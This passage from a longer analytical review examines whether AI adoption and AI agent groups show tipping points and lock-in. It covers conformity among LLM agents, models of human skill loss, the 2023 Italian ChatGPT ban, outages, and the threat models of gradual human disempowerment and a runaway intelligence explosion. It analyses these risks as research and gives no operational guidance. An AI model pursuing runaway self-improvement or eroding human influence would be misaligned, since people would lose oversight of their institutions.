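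Dhayalkar's simulations also come close to testing for divergence, because they started groups at average confidences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With the two smallest models, all three starting points led to the same final average, which is evidence against a second stable state. With several others, the average after 30 rounds still depended on the starting average. That could mean two stable states or slow convergence.

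The way agents update their beliefs can make tipping impossible. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had agents converse in ordinary language but stored their beliefs as numbers outside the language model. After each message, an agent moved its belief part of the way toward the view it had heard. Such averaging is linear, and the researchers proved that it cannot produce a tipping point. As they raised the share of committed agents from 5% to 40% in groups of 20, the average belief of the other agents rose smoothly with all four language models.

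### From artificial groups to deployed ones

The positive results show that self-rewarding training and groups of conforming agents can have alternative stable states. Like the yeast experiments, they don't show how often such states occur outside the laboratory. Hwang and Hwang used models with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the agent experiments reduced each decision to two options. Larger models could make bistability more or less likely. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which favours bistability, but stronger preferences of their own would make it less likely.

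Deployed agents also learn from more than one another's opinions. A software agent can run a program and see that it fails, whatever the majority believes. If agents respond to such evidence, it could remove the second state, much as a steady supply of real data limits the damage from training on synthetic data. A threshold measured in an opinion game should therefore not serve as a safety limit for a group of agents that writes software.

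Developers could test such a group directly by copying it, reversing the majority's position in one copy, and giving both copies the same tasks. They would also have to decide what to do with the agents' earlier notes and files, which are part of the group's state, like the soil in the forest example. Leaving them in place could restore the original position even if the group has two stable states.

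## Models of skill loss and lock-in to AI use

Researchers cannot copy a workforce as they can a group of software agents, so claims that people could become locked in to using AI rest mostly on mathematical models. In the proposed feedback, people who use AI for a task get less practice at doing it themselves, so their unaided skill declines. Working without AI then becomes less worthwhile, so more people use it.

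### Skill loss against crowding

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a population in which each person either works unaided or uses AI. In their main example, unaided work pays s, the person's own skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Work with AI pays

b − c·x

where b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people who use it, and c = 0.25. The term c·x represents *crowding*: AI-assisted work becomes more alike as more people use similar tools, so each piece loses some of its value for originality. The driver is b.

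Skill changes with practice:

ds/dt = ε(1 − s) without AI

ds/dt = ε(η − s) with AI

Skill rises toward 1 in people who work unaided and falls toward a floor, η, in people who use AI. The example sets η to zero. From time to time, people compare their payoff with a randomly chosen person's, and they are more likely to copy that person's way of working if that person's payoff is higher. Occasionally they switch at random.

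In the simplest version, everyone has the average skill, which settles at 1 − x. The advantage of AI over unaided work is then

(b − 0.25x) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + 0.75x

The term +0.75x is the positive feedback. At b = 0.6 and 20% adoption, the payoff is 0.80 for unaided work and 0.55 for AI use, so adoption falls. At 80% adoption, the payoff is 0.20 for unaided work and 0.40 for AI use, so adoption rises. The unstable threshold is near 53% adoption.

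With c = 1.2, the last term would be −0.2x, so more adoption would make AI less attractive and there would be only one stable state. For more than one stable state to exist, skill loss has to outweigh crowding. The exact condition is 1 − η − c > 8m, where m is the rate of random switching.

In the example, m is 0.002. As b rises slowly, adoption climbs to only about 5% by the time b reaches 0.925, then jumps to over 99%. If b then decreases, adoption stays high until b falls to 0.325.

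This version exaggerates lock-in, because people who still work unaided keep practising and are more skilled than average. AI users compare themselves with these people, not with the average person. If ρ is the speed at which skills adapt divided by the speed at which people switch, the feedback from skill loss shrinks by a factor of 1 + ρ, so at ρ = 1 the term +0.75x becomes +0.25x. The folds move to about 0.79 and 0.96. Simulations of 4,000 people with individual skills gave a similar loop.

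The second state disappears when ρ exceeds about 2.8. By Frigerio and colleagues' formula, ρ reaches that value when people keep to one way of working for about four times the half-life of an unpractised skill. They cite half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills. With a half-life of three months, people who kept to one way of working for more than a year would not be collectively locked in.

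Such a population can still split into highly skilled people who work unaided and AI users with little skill left. A survey of unaided skill would then show two peaks, even though the population has only one stable state.

In the model, making AI output more varied can make widespread AI use harder to reverse, because it reduces the crowding that normally holds adoption back. At ρ = 1, lowering c from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the return fold from 0.79 to 0.65 but barely changes the adoption fold, so widespread use would still start at almost the same benefit.

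### Why relearning speed sets the way back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a closely related model, at first with no crowding and almost no random switching. A population of experts adopts AI only if b exceeds 1, because otherwise the first AI user earns less than everyone else and attracts too few imitators. Once everyone depends on AI and has no skill left, the population returns to unaided work only if b falls much lower, below about 0.32 if people relearn at a rate of 0.2 for each time they reconsider how to work, or below 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast.

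A simplified calculation shows where these numbers come from. Suppose people reconsider once a week, and one person in a dependent population stops using AI. After t weeks, this person's skill is 1 − exp(−0.2t). Nearly everyone else uses AI, so if payoffs hardly influence the choice, the person goes back to AI at a rate of about 0.5 per week. The person's average skill while working unaided is then

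0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29

Unaided work spreads only if each person who tries it converts more than one other person before giving up, which requires this average skill to exceed b. Doubling the relearning speed raises the average to 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. In the full calculation, payoffs do influence the choice, so the least skilled give up first. This raises the two thresholds to 0.32 and 0.49.

The return threshold does not depend on how fast skill erodes, because the AI users have no skill left to lose. In simulations with 10,000 people, the threshold was the same when skill eroded four times as fast.

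The speed of erosion matters earlier, while the population still has skill. At b = 0.6, the unstable threshold is at 71% adoption if people lose skill half as fast as they relearn it, but at 48% if they lose it twice as fast. Faster erosion also shortens the period of cheap AI needed to cause lock-in. In simulations with more random switching and equal speeds of erosion and relearning, Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returned it to 0.6. No population stayed dependent after 15 weeks at the higher value, but all of them did after 17 weeks.

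### Why averages do not predict the outcome

Two populations can have the same rate of AI use and the same average skill, yet end in opposite states. Suppose b = 0.6, 70% of people use AI, and average skill is 0.6, with everyone either an expert or without any skill. If all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts, the population returns to unaided work. If 40% of the non-users and 69% of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up using AI.

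This happens because people can copy only what they see. In the first population, unaided work yields 1 on average, so others copy it. In the second, it yields 0.4, less than AI use, and the experts among the AI users lose their skill before others can see how well they would do without AI. In these simulations, a unit of skill held by a non-user affected the outcome about three times as much as a unit held by an AI user.

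For populations that started at 70% adoption, average skill correctly predicted the outcome of 86% of runs. Each group's average skill, together with the variation among non-users, correctly predicted 97%. An observer who measures only part of a population's state can mistake two different starting points for the same one.

### Other models, other feedbacks

The knowledge-collapse model of Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) concerns shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that a doctor who works through a hard case finds an answer for the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. AI supplies the answer but doesn't add to that knowledge. If people respond by making much less effort, general knowledge declines, which makes AI's answers less useful.

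Kallel and El Louadi reduce the model to one equation, in which knowledge G decays at a rate δ and effort e replenishes it at a rate λ:

G(next) = (1 − δ)G + λe

If effort depended only on AI's accuracy, G would settle at the single value λe/δ and decline smoothly as AI improved. For two stable states to exist, effort must also depend steeply enough on existing knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how strongly effort responds to AI. Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. They cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but note that people may have moved the same discussions elsewhere.

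Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, report a critical threshold when AI reaches about 85% of expert capability. In their equations, the state with full skill and no delegation stays stable until AI reaches 100%, so the 85% point is not a fold. It is where average skill fell most steeply in simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. They attribute the early fall to random fluctuations that push people over the threshold. If they are right, the 85% figure should depend on the size of the fluctuations and the length of the run. On their scale, GPT-4 had already reached 86% in March 2023.

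In the same equations, full dependence remains stable however poor AI becomes, because skill falls to zero and even a very weak AI is better than no skill. Park and colleagues also call dependence practically irreversible if AI disappears. But without AI, their equation lets skill grow back from zero, so skill would recover slowly rather than settle in a second stable state.

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) gets a threshold for lock-in by assuming that people with more capacity to solve unfamiliar problems gain disproportionately more from practice. Without these increasing returns, recovery is smooth. Even with them, lock-in can require an extreme loss. In the paper's main example, capacity normally rests at 95% of its maximum and recovers after AI use ends unless it has fallen below about 5%.

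*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) states a theorem that a class of financial-market models has no hysteresis unless something, such as lost skill, accumulates over time. This is consistent with Lambiotte's model, where skill loss is the only positive feedback. If skill never eroded, people would adopt AI when b rose above 1 and abandon it when b fell below 1.

The class that Meng and Chen describe includes a second feedback, in which AI becomes more attractive to each investor as others adopt it. This feedback can produce two stable states by itself, and they find two stable levels of adoption before introducing skill loss. Normally, the market's history would then determine which level it occupies, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Skill loss can widen a hysteresis loop, but a loop can also arise without it. The language-model agents in the previous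 section, for example, had no skill to lose, yet they kept an opinion after the committed agents had gone.

### Testing the premises

Most of these models let unaided skill fall to zero or close to it. Short studies of skill loss cannot show whether this happens. Suppose skill falls by 21% in 12 weeks, the figure Park and colleagues use for doctors who perform colonoscopies. A decline toward zero at 2% per week fits this figure, but so does a decline toward a floor of 70% of the starting level, with the gap above the floor shrinking by 10% per week. After a year, skill would be at 36% of its starting level in the first case and 70% in the second. Park and colleagues fitted one forgetting rate to one observed decline in each of four fields, and a single decline cannot distinguish the two cases.

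In the simplest version of Frigerio and colleagues' example, which has no random switching, both states are stable when b is between 0.25 and 1. A floor of 0.7 narrows this range to between 0.95 and 1.

Bistability is less sensitive to the exact rule by which people imitate higher earners. When Lambiotte had people copy only those who earn more, the bistable range narrowed only from 0.24 to 0.20. But both rules assume that people are short-sighted. At b = 0.6, someone who starts with no skill and relearns at 0.2 per week would earn more unaided than with AI after about five weeks, and would have made up the lost earnings after about 11 weeks. A patient worker would make that investment, and an employer could pay for it. Lock-in in these models therefore depends on people not looking a few months ahead.

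The models also usually give every AI user the same payoff, whatever their skill. If skilled people get more out of AI, the feedback weakens. In one of Lambiotte's examples, letting AI users keep 40% of the value of their own skill reduced the width of the bistable range from 0.24 to 0.05.

AI's benefit is questionable as an external driver of adoption. It may be outside users' control over a few months, but over years their payments fund better models and their output becomes training data. The benefit then becomes part of the system's state, as fishing pressure does when crews respond to the stock. If the benefit only rises, observers also can't see whether adoption would fall back when the benefit declines. Once the benefit passes the adoption fold, high adoption is the only stable state, so mass adoption alone could be an ordinary phase shift.

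A fast rise and fall would not show whether alternative stable states exist either, because lag can widen the loop. In Lambiotte's model with more random switching, the folds are at b = 0.82 and b = 0.48. If people reconsider weekly and b rises from 0.1 to 1.2 in about two years, adoption passes one half only at b = 1.11. When b falls at the same speed, adoption drops below one half at b = 0.19. Lag accounts for nearly two-thirds of the distance between those two points. The shifts came close to the folds in the slowest sweep, but that sweep would take about 70 years.

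Researchers have measured only some of the quantities that decide whether a second state exists.

| Quantity | What it decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run floor of unaided skill | Whether skill loss outweighs crowding | Mostly short-term losses, which do not locate the floor |
| Speed of relearning after long AI use | The benefit below which people return | Lambiotte chose values without fitting them to data |
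| How long people keep to one way of working | How far unaided workers keep their skill | Records of AI use could show this |
| Benefit of AI relative to expert work | Which states are possible | Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI did better on structured tasks and worse on open-ended ones |
| Cost of crowding | How strongly adoption limits itself | Studies find that AI-assisted work is more alike, but the main examples assume the cost |

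### From a possible second state to an actual one

These models show that a workforce could have two stable states if the premises hold and the quantities fall in the right range, but not that any real workforce does. Frigerio and colleagues agree with Lambiotte, but this adds little evidence about real workplaces because both use nearly the same payoffs and skill equations. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) find a fold in a different model but still describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis.

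Battu proposes a more direct test, which is to bring randomly chosen groups to the same final level of AI use by different routes and compare their unaided performance on new problems. To test for lock-in, experimenters would also have to let people choose whether to use AI at the end, and keep measuring until the groups stopped changing. Evidence of two actual states would include:

- **Divergence at the same benefit.** Teams of practised unaided workers and teams that have long relied on AI get the same tasks, tools and prices, yet settle at different levels of adoption and skill.
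- **Individual skill and payoffs.** Regular tests without AI, reported separately for users and non-users, would show whether lost skill keeps people using AI. Otherwise a manager's orders or habit could explain the difference.
- **The effect of temporary retraining.** Experimenters retrain some dependent teams, chosen at random, and then stop. Those teams keep working unaided while the others still rely on AI.
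- **A slow reversal of the price.** Experimenters make AI cheaper and then restore the old price in small steps, waiting at each one for both adoption and skill to settle.

The turnover criterion also applies to these teams. Newcomers who trained without AI could return a dependent team to working without it, while newcomers who never learned to work unaided could make dependence more stable than these models predict. A full turnover might take a few years in a call centre but a whole career in medicine.

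## What bans and outages reveal about dependence on AI

Experiments on whole workforces would take years, but bans and server failures sometimes take AI away from many people at once, for hours or weeks. If their output falls, they were relying on AI. If they go back to AI when access returns, widespread use can survive a short interruption. Neither result shows that the same people could settle into a stable state with little AI use. Lock-in requires that second state, because without it people would end up using AI heavily regardless of where they started.

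To test whether low use is also stable, researchers would have to remove AI long enough for people to rebuild their unaided skill, then restore access and see whether use stays low. A short removal lowers use but barely changes skill, just as cutting down the trees in the earlier forest example left the soil unchanged.

Suppose a group has lost all its unaided skill, fully skilled unaided work yields a payoff of 1, and work with AI yields 0.6. When access returns, people have a reason to keep working without AI only if their skill has recovered to roughly 0.6.

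| Relearning rate per week | Skill after one working day without AI | Skill after four weeks | Weeks to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 18 |

Even at the rate of 0.2 in Lambiotte's main example, a four-week ban would end slightly too early, and an outage of a few hours would change almost nothing.

A fall in output is also ambiguous unless researchers know how much people produced before they had AI. Suppose someone completed 100 tasks per month before using AI and completes 125 with it. If an outage lowers the rate to 100, they rely on AI but have lost no skill. A rate of 90 would suggest that they lost skill, and a rate of 110 would suggest that they learned something from using AI. All three rates are below 125, so researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing output only with the week before the outage.

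### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. Researchers compared Italians with people elsewhere who had kept access.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied financial analysts who cover Italian companies.

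| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues | Bertomeu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Over 36,000 developers | 88,022 developers | 177 analysts covering 112 firms |
| Comparison | Italy with Austria, France and Spain | Italy with France and Portugal | Analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same firm |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Three months before, and the ban itself |
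| Output during the ban | No clear change overall; a rise among less experienced developers | 6.4% lower overall; 15% lower among novices | Forecasts 10.9% less likely |

The two GitHub studies differ most on beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers became slightly more likely to produce something on a given day, up about 2 percentage points from 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their code. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT made mistakes that beginners could not spot. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the increase in accepted code remained statistically significant, but the increase in the main measure of output did not (p = 0.18). An earlier version of the research reported a fall in output that lasted a few days.

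Bonabi and colleagues argue that eight working days are too few to capture the effects of losing ChatGPT. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban, which includes the same four days. The studies also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group includes everyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter. This difference could explain some of the disagreement, but nobody has reanalysed the two datasets in the same way.

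The evidence on analysts is stronger in one respect, because neither GitHub study observed who was using AI. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the analyst study, applied measures that detect AI-generated text. Detected AI use among Italian analysts fell during the ban, and they issued fewer and less accurate forecasts. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI-assisted work.

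#### A leaky removal

Many Italians found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky report a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' addresses, rose by about 9% in the first working week. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) analysed about 15,000 posts on the social network X and found users helping one another get past the block. Searches for substitutes such as PizzaGPT also rose, and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, remained available throughout.

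These leaks probably made the measured effects on output smaller than those of a complete removal. Some people also never stopped using AI, so their behaviour after 28 April can't show whether they would have returned to it.

#### What happened when access came back

Kreitmeir and Raschky's data end on 6 April, but Bonabi and colleagues followed developers for four weeks after the ban ended. They found that overall output had returned to its earlier level. Novices' output was still about 8% below its earlier level, although the evidence for this is weak. Novices had ChatGPT back by then, so needing the tool cannot by itself explain the shortfall. Some may have abandoned projects during the ban or not resumed using AI.

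A full return to AI would not have been evidence of lock-in either. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so most users had little time to lose their skills. Anyone who really stopped using it in April was much like a skilled worker who had not yet adopted AI. If such people went back to it, low use was probably not stable at the benefit AI offered in 2023, and their return would fit an ordinary phase shift. This inference is tentative because people widely expected ChatGPT to come back and may have put off work until it did.

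Share prices looked more like hysteresis. Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI lost about 9% of their value during the ban, relative to less exposed firms and to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. They found no notable reversal in the two months after access returned. But share prices depend on investors' expectations, and the researchers suggest that the ban left investors worried about future regulation. If so, an outside condition had not returned to its old value, and the prices are not evidence of a second stable state.

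### Outages

Outages have technical causes, so they are less likely than a government ban to change what people expect of the law. They also recur often and affect many countries at once, so researchers can average over many events.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether professional investors relied on it. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies with news released just before or during an outage, as expected if investors were using ChatGPT to read new documents. It was also larger for companies whose institutional owners trade frequently. Prices moved less in response to trades, which suggests that fewer people were trading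 on new information.

This is good evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT, but it does not show that they had forgotten how to read company reports. If ChatGPT normally summarized a report in a minute, an investor who could read it in an hour might still skip the trade when ChatGPT was unavailable.

More recent outages are better documented. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu compared disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where traders run programs that exploit price differences, among other strategies. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and the trades it later makes, so Wu could observe the two separately. The table shows how many traders released new programs after an eight-hour disruption, relative to normal.

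| Day | Traders releasing new code (normal = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu suggests that an outage delays code in final testing on the same day and code at an earlier stage two days later. By day three, releases were back to normal or slightly above it (the interval for their ratio to normal includes 1). The four-day total was still about 15% below normal. Making up the earlier losses by then would have taken 1.85 times the normal number of releases on day three.

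The same traders released about as many contracts unrelated to trading as usual, so a general lull in their activity is an unlikely explanation. The evidence from Base, a second blockchain, is more mixed. Traders' own releases of contracts of all kinds fell to 76% of normal while OpenAI's services were down, but releases of trading code did not change across outages at all providers.

Programs that were already running kept trading. Over all outage hours, the number of trades that exploited price differences was 0.99 of normal. These programs have to act within milliseconds, which is too fast to query a language model. They resemble the ageing mussels on Paine's shore, which persisted after young mussels could no longer have replaced them. A market can look independent of AI for as long as its existing programs stay competitive. An observer could not learn whether traders can replace those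 programs without AI until most of them had become obsolete.

The outages of 2025 and 2026 were far too short for that. Wu's analysis covers disruptions lasting one to 24 hours. It leaves out 18 longer ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which affected administrative and compliance services. At least one provider was disrupted during about 14% of all hours, so developers experienced many small pulses, but they usually had alternatives. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions typically use several competing AI tools. An outage at one company therefore cuts off less AI use now than it did in early 2023, and dependence on AI as a whole could be growing even if output drops only slightly during an outage today.

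Italy's four-week ban therefore remains the longest removal among these cases. Countries where ChatGPT has never been available do not count as longer removals, because their people had no access to lose and their circumstances differ in many other ways.

### Skill when the tool is off

Studies that include a period before AI can separate reliance from lost skill, and two of them point in opposite directions.

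In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. Given the sample sizes, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

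This fall is like that of the hypothetical worker who goes from 100 tasks to 90, and it is more worrying than a drop from the AI-assisted level. But the study compared two periods, so a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The doctors also kept using AI for other patients, so the study doesn't show whether their detection rate would have recovered after several months without it.

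The contrasting result comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) of customer support agents who used an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. According to Wu's summary, agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. They correspond to the worker who still completes 110 tasks, although their speed does not show whether their answers were equally good.

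The design of the tools may explain the difference. A suggested reply is a worked example that an agent can remember and reuse. Software that marks a suspicious spot on a screen may let a doctor search less carefully without teaching them to find the next one. This is plausible, but neither study compared the two kinds of tool. Bonabi and colleagues found weak evidence that AI can also help people learn. Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban (p < 0.1).

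If AI teaches its users, the feedback behind lock-in disappears. Frigerio and colleagues' condition for two stable states, that skill loss outweighs crowding, cannot hold if AI users end up at least as skilled as people who work unaided. These users might still use AI all day because it makes them faster, but lost skill would not keep them from stopping. Researchers therefore need to measure skill loss separately for each occupation and tool, and cannot average the colonoscopy and support results into one rate for all work.

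### Refusal is not inability

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a different sign of dependence in February 2026. It had been paying open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

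These developers may still be able to program unaided. One of them avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, but declining 18 extra hours of work doesn't show that they couldn't do it. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour in METR's earlier study to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

Developers who refuse to work without AI show that they value it highly at its current benefit, but they would also refuse if high use were the only stable state. To test whether they have become unable to work without AI, researchers could raise the pay until most agree to try, then compare their performance with their own work from before they used it. If they perform as well as they used to, they had refused because the pay didn't make up for losing AI. If they do worse even when well paid, they may have lost skill, although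 they might also just need a few days to get used to their old tools.

The refusals also distort estimates of how much AI helps. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, an average saving of 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving on the remaining tasks is only 17%. METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true reductions are probably larger.

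An experiment that removed people's access to AI would face the same problem. The people who depend most on AI are the most likely to decline to take part, so results from volunteers could make it look easy to go back to working without AI, even if it is easy only for them.

### How to test reversibility

A proper test would start with teams that have relied on AI for a long time. Experimenters would randomly assign whole teams, because people copy their colleagues, and would pay enough to keep the most dependent workers in the study. Some teams would keep AI throughout, while others would lose every AI tool, including competing products, until regular tests showed that their unaided skill had stopped improving. At a relearning rate of 0.2 per week, people regain 90% of lost skill in about 12 weeks, but at 0.05 per week they need about 46.

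A third group should lose access to AI for only a week. If use stays low after a long removal but not after a short one, rebuilt skill is a plausible cause. If it stays low after both, the interruption itself may have broken a habit.

The experimenters would then restore access to everyone on the same terms and let people choose how to work. Managers should neither require nor forbid AI at this stage, because a standing instruction is a press and could hold a team in either condition.

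| After access returns | Unaided skill is still low | Unaided skill has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Use rises again | Expected with one stable state or two | Low use is not stable at this benefit |
| Use stays low | Something other than skill is keeping people away, such as a changed habit | Evidence for a second stable state, if the teams that kept AI still rely on it |

Where anyone measured use or output after the Italian ban and the outages, the results all fall in the top row. Most belong in the left column or somewhere uncertain between the columns, because nobody tested skill when access returned. A result in the bottom right would support lock-in, but only if it lasted. Teams that stay away from AI for a month may still be slowly returning to it, so experimenters would need to follow them until use levelled off, and preferably until new staff had replaced the original members.

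AI itself may be the hardest condition to control. If the tools improve during a year-long removal, they will be more useful to the teams afterward than they were before. Everyone might then adopt AI even if low use would have been stable a year earlier. Experimenters could avoid this by giving all the teams the same frozen version of the tools before and after the removal. The result would then apply to that version, and a company deciding about a newer one would need to know how much more useful it is.

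## Tipping claims about civilization as a whole

Experimenters can take AI away from some teams and leave it with others, but they cannot do this with civilizations. Yet two prominent claims concern humanity as a whole: that people will gradually lose influence over their institutions and never regain it, and that AI research will begin to accelerate itself in a runaway feedback loop.

### Gradual disempowerment

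Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the fact that economies, cultures and states need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence even when they don't vote, strike or protest. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to replace people, who then lose that influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", even if no AI system seeks power.

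The paper describes several positive feedbacks. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for rules that favour it, which increases their profits. People who expect machines to take over a task invest less in learning it, which makes the machines more necessary. Remedies can also backfire. If a state supports its citizens with taxes on AI profits, the citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on their work.

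Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only positive feedbacks and leaves out organized resistance and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that economic pressure can weaken political and cultural defences and that states with AI-run security forces could suppress protest. The main question is whether resistance grows faster than people lose the means to resist, and neither side provides measurements of this.

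Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the loss of human influence would not require a second stable state. Suppose influence depends on how much institutions need people, and AI permanently reduces that need. Low influence could then be the only stable state, and the change would be an ordinary phase shift. It would last because people would still know how to build AI. A single large redistribution of wealth and power could restore human influence for good in a bistable society, but its effect would fade after a phase shift. People would instead have to change the conditions permanently, for example by reserving certain decisions for humans.

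Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, do report a threshold for a related decline. Their model tracks human cognitive capacity H, data quality Q and AI capability M. The driver u is the degree to which people hand their thinking over to AI. With some constants combined, the equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − kuM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − nuM + r₃

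where the r terms stand for outside help such as education. Wu and colleagues write that a healthy state loses stability once u passes a critical value. But at any fixed u the equations are linear, so they have only one resting point, and it is stable for every u above zero. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, H rests at (1 − u)/u. That is 4 at u = 0.2, 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8, and H climbs back through the same values if u falls. Wu and colleagues locate the threshold where the response bends most sharply, so what they found is at most a steep response. They describe the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated.

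### An intelligence explosion

In the intelligence-explosion argument, better AI does better AI research, which produces even better AI. Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on its strength. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback by its loop gain g, the change that one unit of change causes after one trip round the loop. If g = 0.8, an improvement of 1 leads to further improvements of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total, including the first improvement, is 5. If g = 1.1, each improvement is 10% larger than the last, and the fiftieth trip round the loop produces an improvement about 117 times the size of the first.

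A simple growth equation shows what happens when capability, A, speeds up its own growth:

dA/dt = A^q

At q = 1, every doubling of A takes the same amount of time. At q = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. At q = 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the one before, and A would become infinite after 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. Real growth would run into limits first, such as the supply of chips or energy. The critical value, q = 1, separates slowing growth from accelerating growth, but A has no stable state on either side of it. Runaway growth therefore requires strong enough feedback but does not require a second stable state.

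This remains true if AI has to reach a certain capability before the loop produces runaway growth. The equation dx/dt = x² − 1 has a stable state at −1 and an unstable threshold at 1. Above the threshold, x grows without limit, so the system has a point of no return but only one stable state.

METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 summary of a paper that models whether feedback in AI research could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That is the right question for this claim, and it does not involve hysteresis.

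#### A bend in a trend

Suppose a laboratory finds that the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, has begun to fall seven times faster than before. Either a one-off improvement in training methods or feedback could cause this change. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 7 and g was 0.5, feedback would account for half of the increase, and the rate would then level off. If g was above 1, the rate would keep rising until something limited it. More data could help distinguish these cases, but none of them involves two stable states.

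To look for bistability, the laboratory would have to return to its earlier level of computing power and AI assistance and see whether fast progress continued. It would have to track the rate of progress, because the loss already achieved would not rise again whether or not progress had two stable speeds. The laboratory would still have its old models and know how it made them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a bend of this kind in real data, with strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also compared how well different curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the shape that runaway growth produces), predicted data left out of the fit. A good fit by the hyperbola would be evidence of strong feedback, but not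 of a second stable state.

### Irreversible, self-reinforcing, bistable

Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven cases, from magnets to energy systems, in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* and concluded that abruptness, hysteresis and irreversibility do not typically occur together. One case is an epidemic in which infection gives no immunity. Infections multiply when each infected person infects more than one other, and die out when each infects fewer than one. The growth is self-reinforcing, but there is only one stable state on each side of the threshold.

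| Example | Self-reinforcing? | Irreversible? | Two stable states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic without immunity | Yes | No, if people can reduce transmission | No |
| Using up an oil field | No | Yes | No |
| Shallow lake at a moderate nutrient load | Yes | No, if removing fish clears it | Yes, if the theory is right |

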